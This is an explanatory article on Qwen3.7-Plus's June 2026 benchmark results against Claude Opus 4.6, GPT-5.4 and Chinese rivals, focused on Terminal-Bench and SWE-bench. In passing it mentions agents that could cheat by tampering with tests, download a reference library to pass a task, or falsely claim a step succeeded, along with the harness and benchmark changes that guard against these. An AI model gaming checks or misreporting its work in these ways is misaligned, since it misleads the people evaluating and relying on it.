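# Qwen3.7-Plus benchmark results against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Chinese rivals

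## What is Qwen3.7-Plus, and which models was it compared with?

Qwen3.7-Plus is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it at the start of June 2026 as part of its Qwen family of models. It can process images and video as well as text, and Alibaba built it to carry out long tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. Alibaba released a long list of its test scores alongside those of six rivals: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the United States, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 from China.

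Qwen3.7-Plus is no longer Alibaba's newest model. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 (Xinhua, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and Qwen4-Max in November (Deutscher, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, 2026). The June scores reflect the field as of that spring.

### The release

A preview of Qwen3.7-Plus first appeared around May 14 on LM Arena, a public site that ranks models by user preferences, according to *Qwen 3.7 Plus* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. The full launch followed on June 1 or June 2, depending on the time zone. Digital Applied gives June 1, while the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the Qwen team announced the model on X on Tuesday, June 2. The version that went on sale is a snapshot from May 26, according to Alibaba Cloud's reference page for the model, *qwen3.7-plus*.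 The mid-May preview was therefore probably an earlier build, and users' verdicts on it may not apply exactly to the released version.

The model accepts text, images and video but outputs only text. It can describe a photograph, for example, or write the code for a web page from a sketch. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is one million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Alibaba Cloud also lists a limit of 262,144 tokens for the model's reasoning before it answers.

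Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3.7-Plus, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Without them, outsiders cannot run, study or alter the model on their own hardware. Customers can use it only over the internet, through the Qwen Chat site or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. An outsider checking Alibaba's scores therefore has to send every question to Alibaba's servers and rely on the company's dated snapshots to know which version is answering.

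Alibaba began withholding the weights of its top Qwen models in late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Less capable models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, stayed free to download. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026) still treats the closed release of Qwen3.7-Plus as a big departure for a family that companies such as Airbnb had adopted because it was open.

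### Its two closest relatives

Qwen3.7-Max came out in May, a couple of weeks before Plus. Alibaba Cloud describes it as the largest and most capable model of the 3.7 series, and at launch it accepted only text. Plus is cheaper and also accepts visual input. The Decoder's *Qwen3.7-Plus is Alibaba's bid...* describes Plus as a multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of input) built on the text-only Qwen3.7. Alibaba hasn't disclosed Max's size or architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Plus shares.

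The May 20 version of Max was text-only, but a snapshot dated June 8 also accepts images and video. Comparisons of Plus with "Max" based on the launch material use the May 20 version.

Qwen3.7-Plus directly succeeds Qwen3.6-Plus, which is also a closed model. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* recommended Qwen3.6-Plus as the flagship for image and video work, with a one-million-token context and support for videos up to two hours long. So Qwen3.7-Plus's image input and long context were not new in June. Alibaba promoted the new model as a single system that can click through a graphical interface and type commands in the same job.

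### The six rivals

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are proprietary models. Google was still selling its Gemini 3.1 Pro under the label "preview" in June 2026.

The Chinese models in the comparison include DeepSeek-V4-Pro from DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, and Kimi K2.6 from the startup Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's V4 models have open weights, and Digital Applied recommends them to buyers who need to run a model on their own machines. Moonshot AI followed Kimi K2.6 in July with Kimi K3, which it describes as the largest open-source model in the world.

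*Qwen3.7*, Alibaba Cloud's May launch post for Qwen3.7-Max, had already compared that model with Claude Opus 4.6 and the same three Chinese systems. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling newer models, which affects how fair the Qwen3.7-Plus comparison was.

### How a test of an agent works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In the simplest kind, the model answers a few hundred questions, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Many of the tests in Alibaba's list instead examine the model as an agent, which means it works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task is done.

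Suppose the task is to repair a small program that adds up invoices and crashes whenever an invoice is empty. The model can only write text, so the tester needs a harness, the software around the model that passes it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. The harness sends the model a description of the fault, and the model replies with a command to run the program. The harness runs it and sends back the error message, which names line 40. The model then writes a command to open the file. Line 40 divides by the number of items on the invoice, so the model writes an edit that makes the program return zero when there are none. It has the harness run the program again, and when there is no crash, it outputs a message that the job is finished. The tester then applies the scoring rule, which counts the task as solved if the repaired program passes a set of checks.

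The harness in this example offered two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Alibaba used the same two kinds of tool when it tested Qwen3.7-Max on repairing real software. Harnesses also differ in other ways. One may stop the agent after ten minutes and another after five hours, or one may cut a long error message short and lose the part that mentions line 40. The same model can therefore earn different scores on the same tasks, and if the testers used different harnesses for two models, that may explain some of the gap between them. In the May post, Alibaba Cloud describes training Qwen3.7-Max on the same tasks under many different harnesses so that it would not learn tricks that work in only one.

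Chance also affects scores, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For the SkillsBench benchmark, Alibaba gave Qwen3.7-Max 78 tasks and averaged five runs. Each task is worth about 1.3 points out of 100, so two models one point apart differ, on average, by less than one task.

Some qualities, such as whether a web page looks good, can't be graded pass or fail by an automatic check. Testers often use a model judge instead, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. In Alibaba's own web-design benchmark, software displays the finished page and a judge model assesses it. Different judges favor different things, so changing the judge can change the scores. On one test of tool use, Alibaba had to use Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge because the official judges were no longer available, which makes its results hard to compare with older ones.

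### Reasoning effort

A modern model can write out long private reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning effort setting controls how long it reasons. In the invoice example, a model on low effort might only patch line 40, while on high effort it might also check what happens if an invoice has items but no prices. More reasoning often helps, but it takes more time and costs more money.

Developers have no common scale for the effort setting. In Alibaba's comparison, the highest level tested was "xhigh" for GPT-5.4 and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6. The "Max" in "Opus 4.6 Max" and "DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max" refers to this setting, but Qwen3.7-Max is a separate model from Qwen3.7-Plus.

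A model's rank can depend on reasoning effort settings, so a score reported without its setting is hard to interpret. On Artificial Analysis's composite index of ten tests, Qwen3.7-Max came fifth or seventh depending on the reasoning levels of the models around it, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

### Who ran the test

A developer-reported score is one that the company behind the model published. An outside score comes from a tester other than that company, such as Artificial Analysis or LM Arena. Nearly all the figures in Alibaba's launch material for Qwen3.7-Plus are developer-reported.

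That is normal practice and not a sign of dishonesty, but a developer chooses which benchmarks to show and knows its own model well enough to pick a harness and settings that suit it. It may take less care over a competitor's model. Alibaba's May post also marks several of the benchmarks as internal, including the web-design test and a set of long office tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

Outside testers treat the models more evenly, but their harness may still suit one model better than another, and they may leave a setting at its default when the developer would have raised it. If an outside score is lower than the developer's, the first thing to check is whether both ran the same test.

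Demonstrations are weaker evidence than either kind of score. In Alibaba's most striking demonstration of Qwen3.7-Plus, an agent built an app for learning English vocabulary. The Decoder reports Alibaba's claim that the agent worked for more than eleven hours and wrote over 10,000 lines of code, testing the app through its graphical interface as it went. This shows the kind of job Alibaba has in mind, but it is a single success that the company selected. Alibaba didn't say how many attempts failed, and no rival was given the same job.

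### Alibaba's own summary

PulseAugur's *Alibaba Qwen3.7-Plus shows multimodal and text performance gains* reproduces two X posts in which Alibaba summarized the results. The company wrote that the model's text performance "approaches Max-tier models across the board". For images and video, it described a broad improvement in the abilities an agent needs to understand complex visual material, rather than isolated gains.

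The claim about text is more modest than some retellings of it. "Approaches" implies that Plus is still behind, but The Decoder reports that the team described it as on par with max-tier models. "Max-tier" is also vague. It most naturally refers to Alibaba's own Max line, in which case the claim only compares two Alibaba models and doesn't show whether either matches Claude or GPT. "Across the board" is a stronger claim, because a few tests on which Plus falls well short of Max would refute it.

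The other half of the claim, that the model is strong at seeing and acting, does invite comparison with the American systems. Alibaba Cloud also lists planning over many steps and tuning code for graphics chips as strengths. Journalists interpreted the same scores differently. VentureBeat judged the model competitive but below Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder put it well ahead of both at operating graphical interfaces and in the lead on terminal work, where an agent types commands instead of clicking, but behind Claude Opus 4.6 on several pure coding tests.

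## Did Qwen3.7-Plus beat Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench?

Qwen3.7-Plus beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the companies' own figures. Alibaba reported 70.3% for Plus, and Anthropic had reported 65.4% for Opus 4.6. The companies tested their models separately, and differences in harness, time limits and computing power can change a score on this benchmark by more than that 4.9-point gap. In outside results on a corrected version of the benchmark, run with its standard harness, Opus 4.6 scored higher, at 63.8% to Plus's 52.8%.

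### How the benchmark works

Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. The first version came out in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Nearly every leading AI company adopted it, but Merrill and Shaw (2025) explained in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that some tasks were unreliable. One involved downloading from YouTube, which changed its defenses against bots so often that a method could work one day and fail the next. The developers released version 2.0, which was harder and more carefully checked, on November 7, 2025.

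Alibaba's score is for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the tasks as ranging from easy to hard across 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games.

Each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so every attempt starts from the same state and a careless command can't damage the tester's machine. The reference solution shows that the task is possible.

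Inside the container, the agent can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could, including reading and changing files, installing software, starting programs and often going online. The instruction gives the goal but not the steps. Epoch AI, a research organization that follows AI progress, points out that the model has to plan the steps itself while keeping track of the files and the programs that are running.

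The benchmark's developers supply a plain harness called Terminus 2, which works with any model. The model writes out the keys to press, Terminus 2 sends them to the terminal, and the model receives the text that appears on the screen. The terminal stays open between steps, so a program the agent has started can keep running while the agent does something else. Testers can instead use harnesses made by AI companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the public leaderboard ranks pairs of a model and a harness.

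When the agent stops or runs out of time, the tester runs the automatic tests on its work. The agent gets credit for a task only if its work passes every test, so passing nine out of ten counts as a failure. Testers usually average the score over several runs of the whole set of tasks.

### One task from start to finish

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, quotes a task that uses Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The agent must train a model on the reviews in a folder called "data" using fastText, a library for building programs that sort text into categories. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and correctly classify at least 62% of a set of reviews that the agent never sees. The agent must save it as /app/model.bin.

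An agent might begin by listing the files in the folder and printing a few reviews to check their format. fastText takes plain text with a label at the start of each line, so if the reviews are in another format, the agent has to write a short program to convert them. It may also have to install fastText, and the installation can fail if the container lacks a compiler or other required software.

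Next the agent trains a first model. Suppose it classifies well but takes up 400 megabytes. The agent could shrink it by dropping rare words or compressing the stored numbers, but either change may lower its accuracy. The agent can't see the private reviews, so a careful one sets aside some of the reviews it has and uses them to estimate the model's accuracy. It then adjusts the settings and retrains until both the size and the estimated accuracy look safe, and copies the result to the right place.

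The tests load the saved file, check its size and try it on the private reviews. A model with 61% accuracy gets no credit, nor does an accurate one saved in the wrong folder. An agent can also fail the task by running out of time during a slow training run, or out of memory while loading the reviews. How often that happens depends partly on the limits the tester sets.

### The published scores

The table shows the scores on version 2.0 that the companies published. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from the model's launch post by OpenAI.

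| Model | Score (%) | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1 | OpenAI |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 70.3 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 69.7 | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9 | Alibaba's comparison |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7 | Alibaba's comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | Anthropic, repeated by Alibaba |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 61.6 | Alibaba |

Alibaba almost certainly copied the Opus 4.6 score from Anthropic instead of running the test itself. Anthropic published a score of 65.4 in February, and Alibaba used the same number in its May comparison for Qwen3.7-Max, according to CodingFleet, a company that sells AI coding tools. A fresh set of runs would be unlikely to match it to the decimal. Alibaba did retest its rivals on another coding benchmark after correcting faulty tasks, but Alibaba Cloud mentions no such retest for Terminal-Bench in its notes.

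Anthropic's figure of 65.4% for Opus 4.6 has some outside support. TechInformed reported that the benchmark's public leaderboard listed the model at 62.9% with Terminus 2, plus or minus 2.7 points, a range that includes Anthropic's figure.

Qwen3.7-Plus leads Max by 0.6 points, or about half a task, and leads its predecessor, Qwen3.6-Plus, by 8.7 points. Qwen3.6-Plus had narrowly passed an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 59.3%, according to *Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus Beats Claude 4.5 Opus on Terminal Coding Benchmarks*. On Alibaba's numbers, the Plus line went from just above Opus 4.5 to comfortably above Opus 4.6 in two months.

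### Where GPT-5.4 stood

The Decoder wrote that Qwen3.7-Plus led on terminal work, but the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 is 4.8 points higher. Alibaba's earlier chart for Qwen3.7-Max may have added to the confusion. Max led that chart with 69.7, but judging by The Decoder's description, the chart didn't include GPT-5.4.

One could argue for setting OpenAI's score aside, because GPT-5.4 does far better in one harness than in another. The Terminal-Bench team measured 76.0% for it in Codex CLI and only 55.1% in Terminus 2, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project. OpenAI's 75.1% is so close to the Codex CLI result that the company probably used that harness, which is its own, or something like it. Alibaba tested Max in Terminus 2. Someone comparing only Terminus 2 scores could set 70.3% for Plus against 55.1% for GPT-5.4 and conclude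 that Plus won easily.

That conclusion would also be a mistake. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that on version 2.1, OpenAI's models lose up to 29.9 points when a tester switches from Codex CLI to Terminus 2, but that the gap closes when the agent gets a bigger budget for each task. It concluded that the models lacked time rather than ability. Alibaba gave Max five hours per task, and with the same limit GPT-5.4 would probably have scored well above 55.1 in Terminus 2 too.

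GPT-5.4 therefore has the highest of the published scores given here for models in Alibaba's comparison, and the claim that Plus led is true only if GPT-5.4 is excluded.

### How much time and computing power did each model get?

Alibaba Cloud says it tested Qwen3.7-Max with Terminus 2 and allowed the agent five hours, 12 processors and 24 gigabytes of memory on each task. The model could take in 256,000 tokens at once and write up to 80,000 in a single reply, and at every turn it could either reason at length or answer straight away. The published score is the average of five runs.

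Alibaba probably tested Plus the same way, since the two models came out within two weeks of each other, but it does change its setup between releases. For Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from the spring, it used three hours, 32 processors and 48 gigabytes, according to Qwen's documentation. That is less time than Max had but twice the memory. Even between Qwen models, a small difference in Terminal-Bench scores may partly reflect the settings.

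The benchmark's developers set limits for each task, with more memory or time for the heavy ones. A flat five hours is very generous by comparison. When Vals AI ran version 2.1 under a time limit, no model on its list averaged more than 21 minutes per task. Most tasks need far less than five hours, but a long limit helps on the few where an agent has to compile a big program or train a model, and it gives a slow agent time to recover from an early mistake.

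Alibaba's settings would be fair if it had applied them to every model in the table, but it reused Anthropic's figure of 65.4% for Opus 4.6. The comparison is therefore fair only if Anthropic's settings were equally generous. Opus 4.6's leaderboard result of 62.9% suggests that it needed no special allowances to get near 65.4%, but we can't infer from it how high the model would have scored with five hours and 24 gigabytes.

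### What extra computing power does to a score

In 2026, Anthropic measured how memory and processing power affect Terminal-Bench results. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the study began after Anthropic's own scores on version 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems, most of which the model hadn't caused.

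The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommended limits. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended memory but shut it down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end the whole attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource allowances, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended amounts, container failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed. Most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit would have given a wrong answer anyway.

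The score began to climb once the limits exceeded three times the recommended amounts. Container failures fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Agents were solving tasks in ways the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing very large software packages or running heavy test programs. The total gain from the strictest setting to the most generous was 6 points, and a gain that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

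One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

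Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Plus's lead over Opus 4.6 is bigger than that, but smaller than the 6-point difference Anthropic found between the tightest and loosest limits on memory and processing power. Alibaba's 24 gigabytes of memory is more than three times the recommended amount for any task that calls for less than 8, so it may fall in the range where extra memory starts to raise scores. Anthropic varied only memory and processing power, so a longer time limit could add to the effect.

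Anthropic makes Opus 4.6, so it has an interest in how people read these leads. But it published the study months before Qwen3.7-Plus appeared, and Terminal-Bench's developers have since adopted the study's method to set their own limits. Anthropic found the same pattern in several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

### Is a lead of 4.9 points more than luck?

A 4.9-point lead on 89 tasks is about 4.4 tasks. Even under identical settings, a lead of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

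The 89 tasks can be treated as a sample of all the terminal work that someone might give an agent. A different 89 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and for a score $p$ on $n$ tasks it is at most about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This comes to 4.8 points for Plus, with $p = 0.703$ and $n = 89$, and 5.0 for Opus 4.6. These are upper limits because averaging several runs removes part of the error, though not the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

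If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between the models' scores would be $\sqrt{4.8^2 + 5.0^2}$, or about 7 points, and a lead of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance. But both models faced the same tasks, and an easier set of tasks would tend to raise both scores, so the real uncertainty about the difference is probably smaller than 7 points.

How much smaller depends on the tasks that only one of the models solved. Suppose each model had made a single run, and Plus had solved 14 tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, while Opus 4.6 had solved 10 that Plus failed. Plus would lead by four tasks, but if the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 54% of the time. The strongest evidence a four-task lead could provide would be if Plus had solved everything Opus 4.6 solved and four more tasks. Even that would happen by chance one time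 in eight, so a single run of each model could not establish a lead this small by the usual standard of one in twenty.

Alibaba averaged five runs for Max and probably did the same for Plus. If Plus succeeded slightly more often than Opus 4.6 on many tasks, five runs might be enough to show it. Checking this would require both companies' results for each task, which the overall percentages don't provide.

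Chance can also move a score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at repairing software on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. SWE-bench Verified has several times as many tasks as Terminal-Bench, so scores from single runs on Terminal-Bench may vary even more.

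### What outside testers found

On May 6, 2026, almost four weeks before Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench's developers released version 2.1, which fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, according to the release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests required Spark SQL. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.1, had already published its own corrected version, which contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes.

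Most models did better after the repairs. Opus 4.6 gained the most in Claude Code, rising 12.1 points from 58.0% to 70.1%, but it gained only 0.9 points in Terminus 2. The order of the models hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The repairs also matter for Alibaba's claim because, on version 2.0, an agent with five hours and 24 gigabytes could avoid many of the failures that the tight standard limits caused. Part of Plus's lead on that version may come from its looser limits.

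Plus scored 52.8% when Vals AI tested it on version 2.1 with Terminus 2. Vals AI doesn't list Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the Terminal-Bench team ran both on the same version, and Snorkel AI gives the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the remaining figure, for Plus in Claude Code, in *LongHorizon-Harness*. They work at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business, so the score is developer-reported.

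| Model | Score in Terminus 2 (%) | Score in a company's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8 (Vals AI); 70.7 (Terminal-Bench team) | 67.1 in Gemini CLI (Terminal-Bench team) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.8 (Terminal-Bench team) | 70.1 in Claude Code (Terminal-Bench team) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 61.1 (Vals AI) | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9 (Vals AI) | 58.6 in Claude Code (official leaderboard) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8 (Terminal-Bench team) | 77.3 in Codex CLI (Terminal-Bench team) |
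| Kimi K2.6 | 53.6 (Vals AI) | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 53.2 (Vals AI) | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 52.8 (Vals AI) | 69.7 in Claude Code (Alibaba) |

In Terminus 2, Opus 4.6 is 11 points ahead of Plus. The two scores come from different testers, but Vals AI, which tested Plus, doesn't seem to be the stricter one. Both testers ran Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, in Terminus 2 and got 80.5%. Vals AI's score is 1.6 points lower than the official one for GPT-5.5, but 2.4 points higher for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.8 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 would probably have finished well ahead of Plus if Vals AI had tested it too.

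Official figures can also differ from each other. The Terminal-Bench team's comparison of the two versions lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with Terminus 2 at 70.7%, while the version 2.1 leaderboard lists the same combination at 65.6%. This 5.1-point difference is about as large as the lead Alibaba reported over Opus 4.6.

Vals AI's results also contradict Alibaba's comparisons among its own models. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Plus scored slightly higher than Max and 8.7 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus. Vals AI found it 8.2 points behind Max and no better than Qwen3.6-Plus. Vals AI's percentages are consistent with three runs of the 89 tasks, or 267 attempts, of which Qwen3.6-Plus would have solved 142 and Qwen3.7-Plus 141.

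Every Chinese model in both tables scored lower with Vals AI than in Alibaba's comparison, even though version 2.1 is easier. Plus fell the most, by 17.5 points, compared with 13.1 for Kimi K2.6 and less than 9 for each of the other two Qwen models. Tighter limits are the obvious explanation for the general drop, but they explain less well why Plus fell so much more than Max. If time were the main problem, Max would probably have dropped more, because it averaged over 15 minutes per task and Plus under 11. A lower reasoning setting or a poor fit with Terminus 2 could also have contributed.

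In Claude Code the two models scored almost the same, with 69.7% for Plus and 70.1% for Opus 4.6. This is Plus's best result on version 2.1, and it shows that its 70.3% on the older version wasn't a fluke. Ma and colleagues averaged three runs and followed Alibaba's setup for its Qwen models, so their run may have had looser limits than the official one for Opus 4.6, but Plus still didn't score higher.

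Ma and colleagues then raised Plus to 77.2% without changing the model. Their new harness, LongHorizon-Harness, divides the work among three copies of Plus. The first keeps a written record of the remaining work and sets the next step. The second carries out that step in Claude Code, starting with a clean memory each time. The third inspects the files and running programs, which it may not change, and reports whether the step succeeded. Only the third copy's findings go into the record, so a false claim of success by the second can't affect later steps.

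The 7.5-point gain came with 24% fewer tokens than Claude Code used alone. It was largest on system administration and games, where an agent has to keep track of many changes, while scores fell slightly on some short analytical tasks. The harness allows up to 25 rounds of 30 minutes each, so extra time may explain some of the improvement if the usual limits didn't apply. Alibaba's own researchers gained more points by changing the software around Plus than separated Plus from Opus 4.6 in the launch comparison.

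Artificial Analysis scored Plus at 47.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks. This lower score doesn't contradict the other results, because the tasks are different.

### Newer versions and current scores

Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 no longer separate the best models well. GPT-6 Astra leads the official leaderboard for version 2.1 with 87.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads Vals AI's list with 87.6%. Qwen3.7-Plus ranked 57th of 76 entries on Vals AI's list at the start of October.

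The developers had already started on a harder version. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with 74 tasks, including circuit design, formal proofs and music scores, and the best models solved about 34% of them, according to the Terminal-Bench announcement. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, compared with 4.9 on version 2.1. The developers also moved the tests into a separate container, which makes it harder for an agent to cheat by tampering with them, and they now tell the agent how much time it has.

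In version 4.0, the developers addressed the problem of limits. Using Anthropic's method, they ran the tasks with far more computing power than necessary, then chose allowances that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach, according to the Terminal-Bench release notes. Under rules like these, Alibaba's five-hour limit would have given Plus no advantage. The developers also dropped eight tasks, two of them because every current leading model solved them every time, which left 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

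Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score on version 4.0, at 64.8%. On the latest version, 4.1, a system called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each, according to Snorkel AI.

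## How did it do on other coding and tool-use tests?

Qwen3.7-Plus trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by two to seven points on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, NL2Repo and MCP-Atlas. It roughly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and LiveCodeBench. Its biggest improvement was in planning, where its score on one benchmark rose by half in two months.

These results seem inconsistent with the lead over Opus 4.6 that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but that lead disappears when both models take a terminal test under more similar conditions, including in figures that Alibaba published later.

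### Repairing reported bugs

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported in real Python software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human reviewers checked the problems, according to LLM Stats. For each problem, the agent gets the report and a copy of the project from before its developers fixed the fault.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong day for anyone who hasn't set a time zone. The agent has to find and change the lines responsible, which may be far from the code that displays the date. The tester then runs automatic tests that failed before the developers' own fix, to check that the bug is gone, along with tests that passed all along, to catch repairs that break something else. As on Terminal-Bench, the agent gets credit only if every test passes.

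Qwen3.7-Plus scored 77.7% on Alibaba's figures, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 78.8%, so the newer model solved about five fewer problems out of 500. That drop is too small to mean much, but the new model is not visibly better at this kind of repair.

DeepSeek published a similar comparison for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the table below, the two Qwen models' scores come from Alibaba and the rest from DeepSeek. The last column shows scores on a test of tool use.

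| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | MCP-Atlas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 57.3 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6 | 55.4 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 54.2 | – | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.4 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.7 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 57.7 | – | 67.2 |
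| GLM-5.1 | – | 58.4 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, five models from five companies finished within 0.6 points, or three problems, of each other. FlowHunt, a site that collects benchmark results, now calls the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Of the models with listed scores, only Plus fell clearly below this group.

SWE-bench Pro uses longer repairs, which often involve several files, and includes languages other than Python. Plus scored 57.6%, almost the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Digital Applied wrote that Plus was below Opus 4.6 on this test, but it gave Plus the higher score, 57.6 to 57.3. It also quoted a score of 59.5 for Kimi K2.6 from Alibaba's comparison, slightly higher than the one DeepSeek listed for that model.

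Plus's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro later grew, although Plus's own score stayed at 57.6%. In August, Qwen released a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a results table that listed Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. According to the table's notes, this is the officially reported score, while the other models were tested on a version with faulty tasks corrected. The 4.2-point lead therefore compares results from two versions of the test, and the near tie in June is probably more accurate.

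SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same method to projects in other programming languages, such as Java and Rust. Plus scored 75.8%, compared with the 77.8% that Alibaba listed for Opus 4.6. SWE-bench Multimodal adds reports with pictures, such as a screenshot of a broken chart. Plus led that test 30.0% to 27.1% in the August table, though the public set that Qwen used is much smaller than SWE-bench Verified.

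### Writing new code

NL2Repo tests whether an agent can write a whole software library. The agent starts with an empty folder and a written description of what the library should do. It has to decide how to divide the code into files, write them all and make them work together. The tester then runs the agent's code against the tests from the real library that the description was based on.

An agent could simply download that library, which already exists online, so Qwen blocked commands that tried to fetch the original. Plus scored 41.1% on NL2Repo and Opus 4.6 scored 47.6%. Apart from Terminal-Bench, this was the largest gap between the two on the public coding tests. Qwen ran NL2Repo in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, which may have suited Opus 4.6 better. But Plus got one of its best terminal results in the same harness, so it can work well there.

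LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. For each one, the model writes a short program from scratch, which has to give the right output on a set of test inputs. Plus scored 89.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 88.8%, a gap too small to separate them. Alibaba used version 6, whose problems had been public for about a year by June 2026, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

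SciCode's problems come from scientific research. Each problem breaks a calculation, such as simulating how particles move, into steps. The model writes a function for each step, and later functions use the earlier ones. Alibaba reported 51.3% for Plus and 53.5% for Qwen3.7-Max.

Artificial Analysis measured 45.5% for Plus on SciCode, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, which described the outside results as preliminary. Alibaba reported 51.3%, which is 5.8 points higher. Testers can run SciCode with or without background notes written by scientists, and they can score single steps or only complete problems. A difference in the notes or the prompts could explain the gap, and would also mean that Alibaba's figure can't be compared with other models' scores from Artificial Analysis.

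Plus did much worse on DeepSWE than on older tests such as SWE-bench Verified, so its high score there evidently didn't carry over to longer and less familiar work. FlowHunt describes DeepSWE as 113 long software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and grade with hidden tests. Since the tasks don't come from existing repairs, a model can't have seen the answers on GitHub. Qwen's August table gives Plus 14.2% on version 1.1, barely above the 13.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download. Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size, reached 42.2%. The table has no score for Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74.2% on FlowHunt's list.

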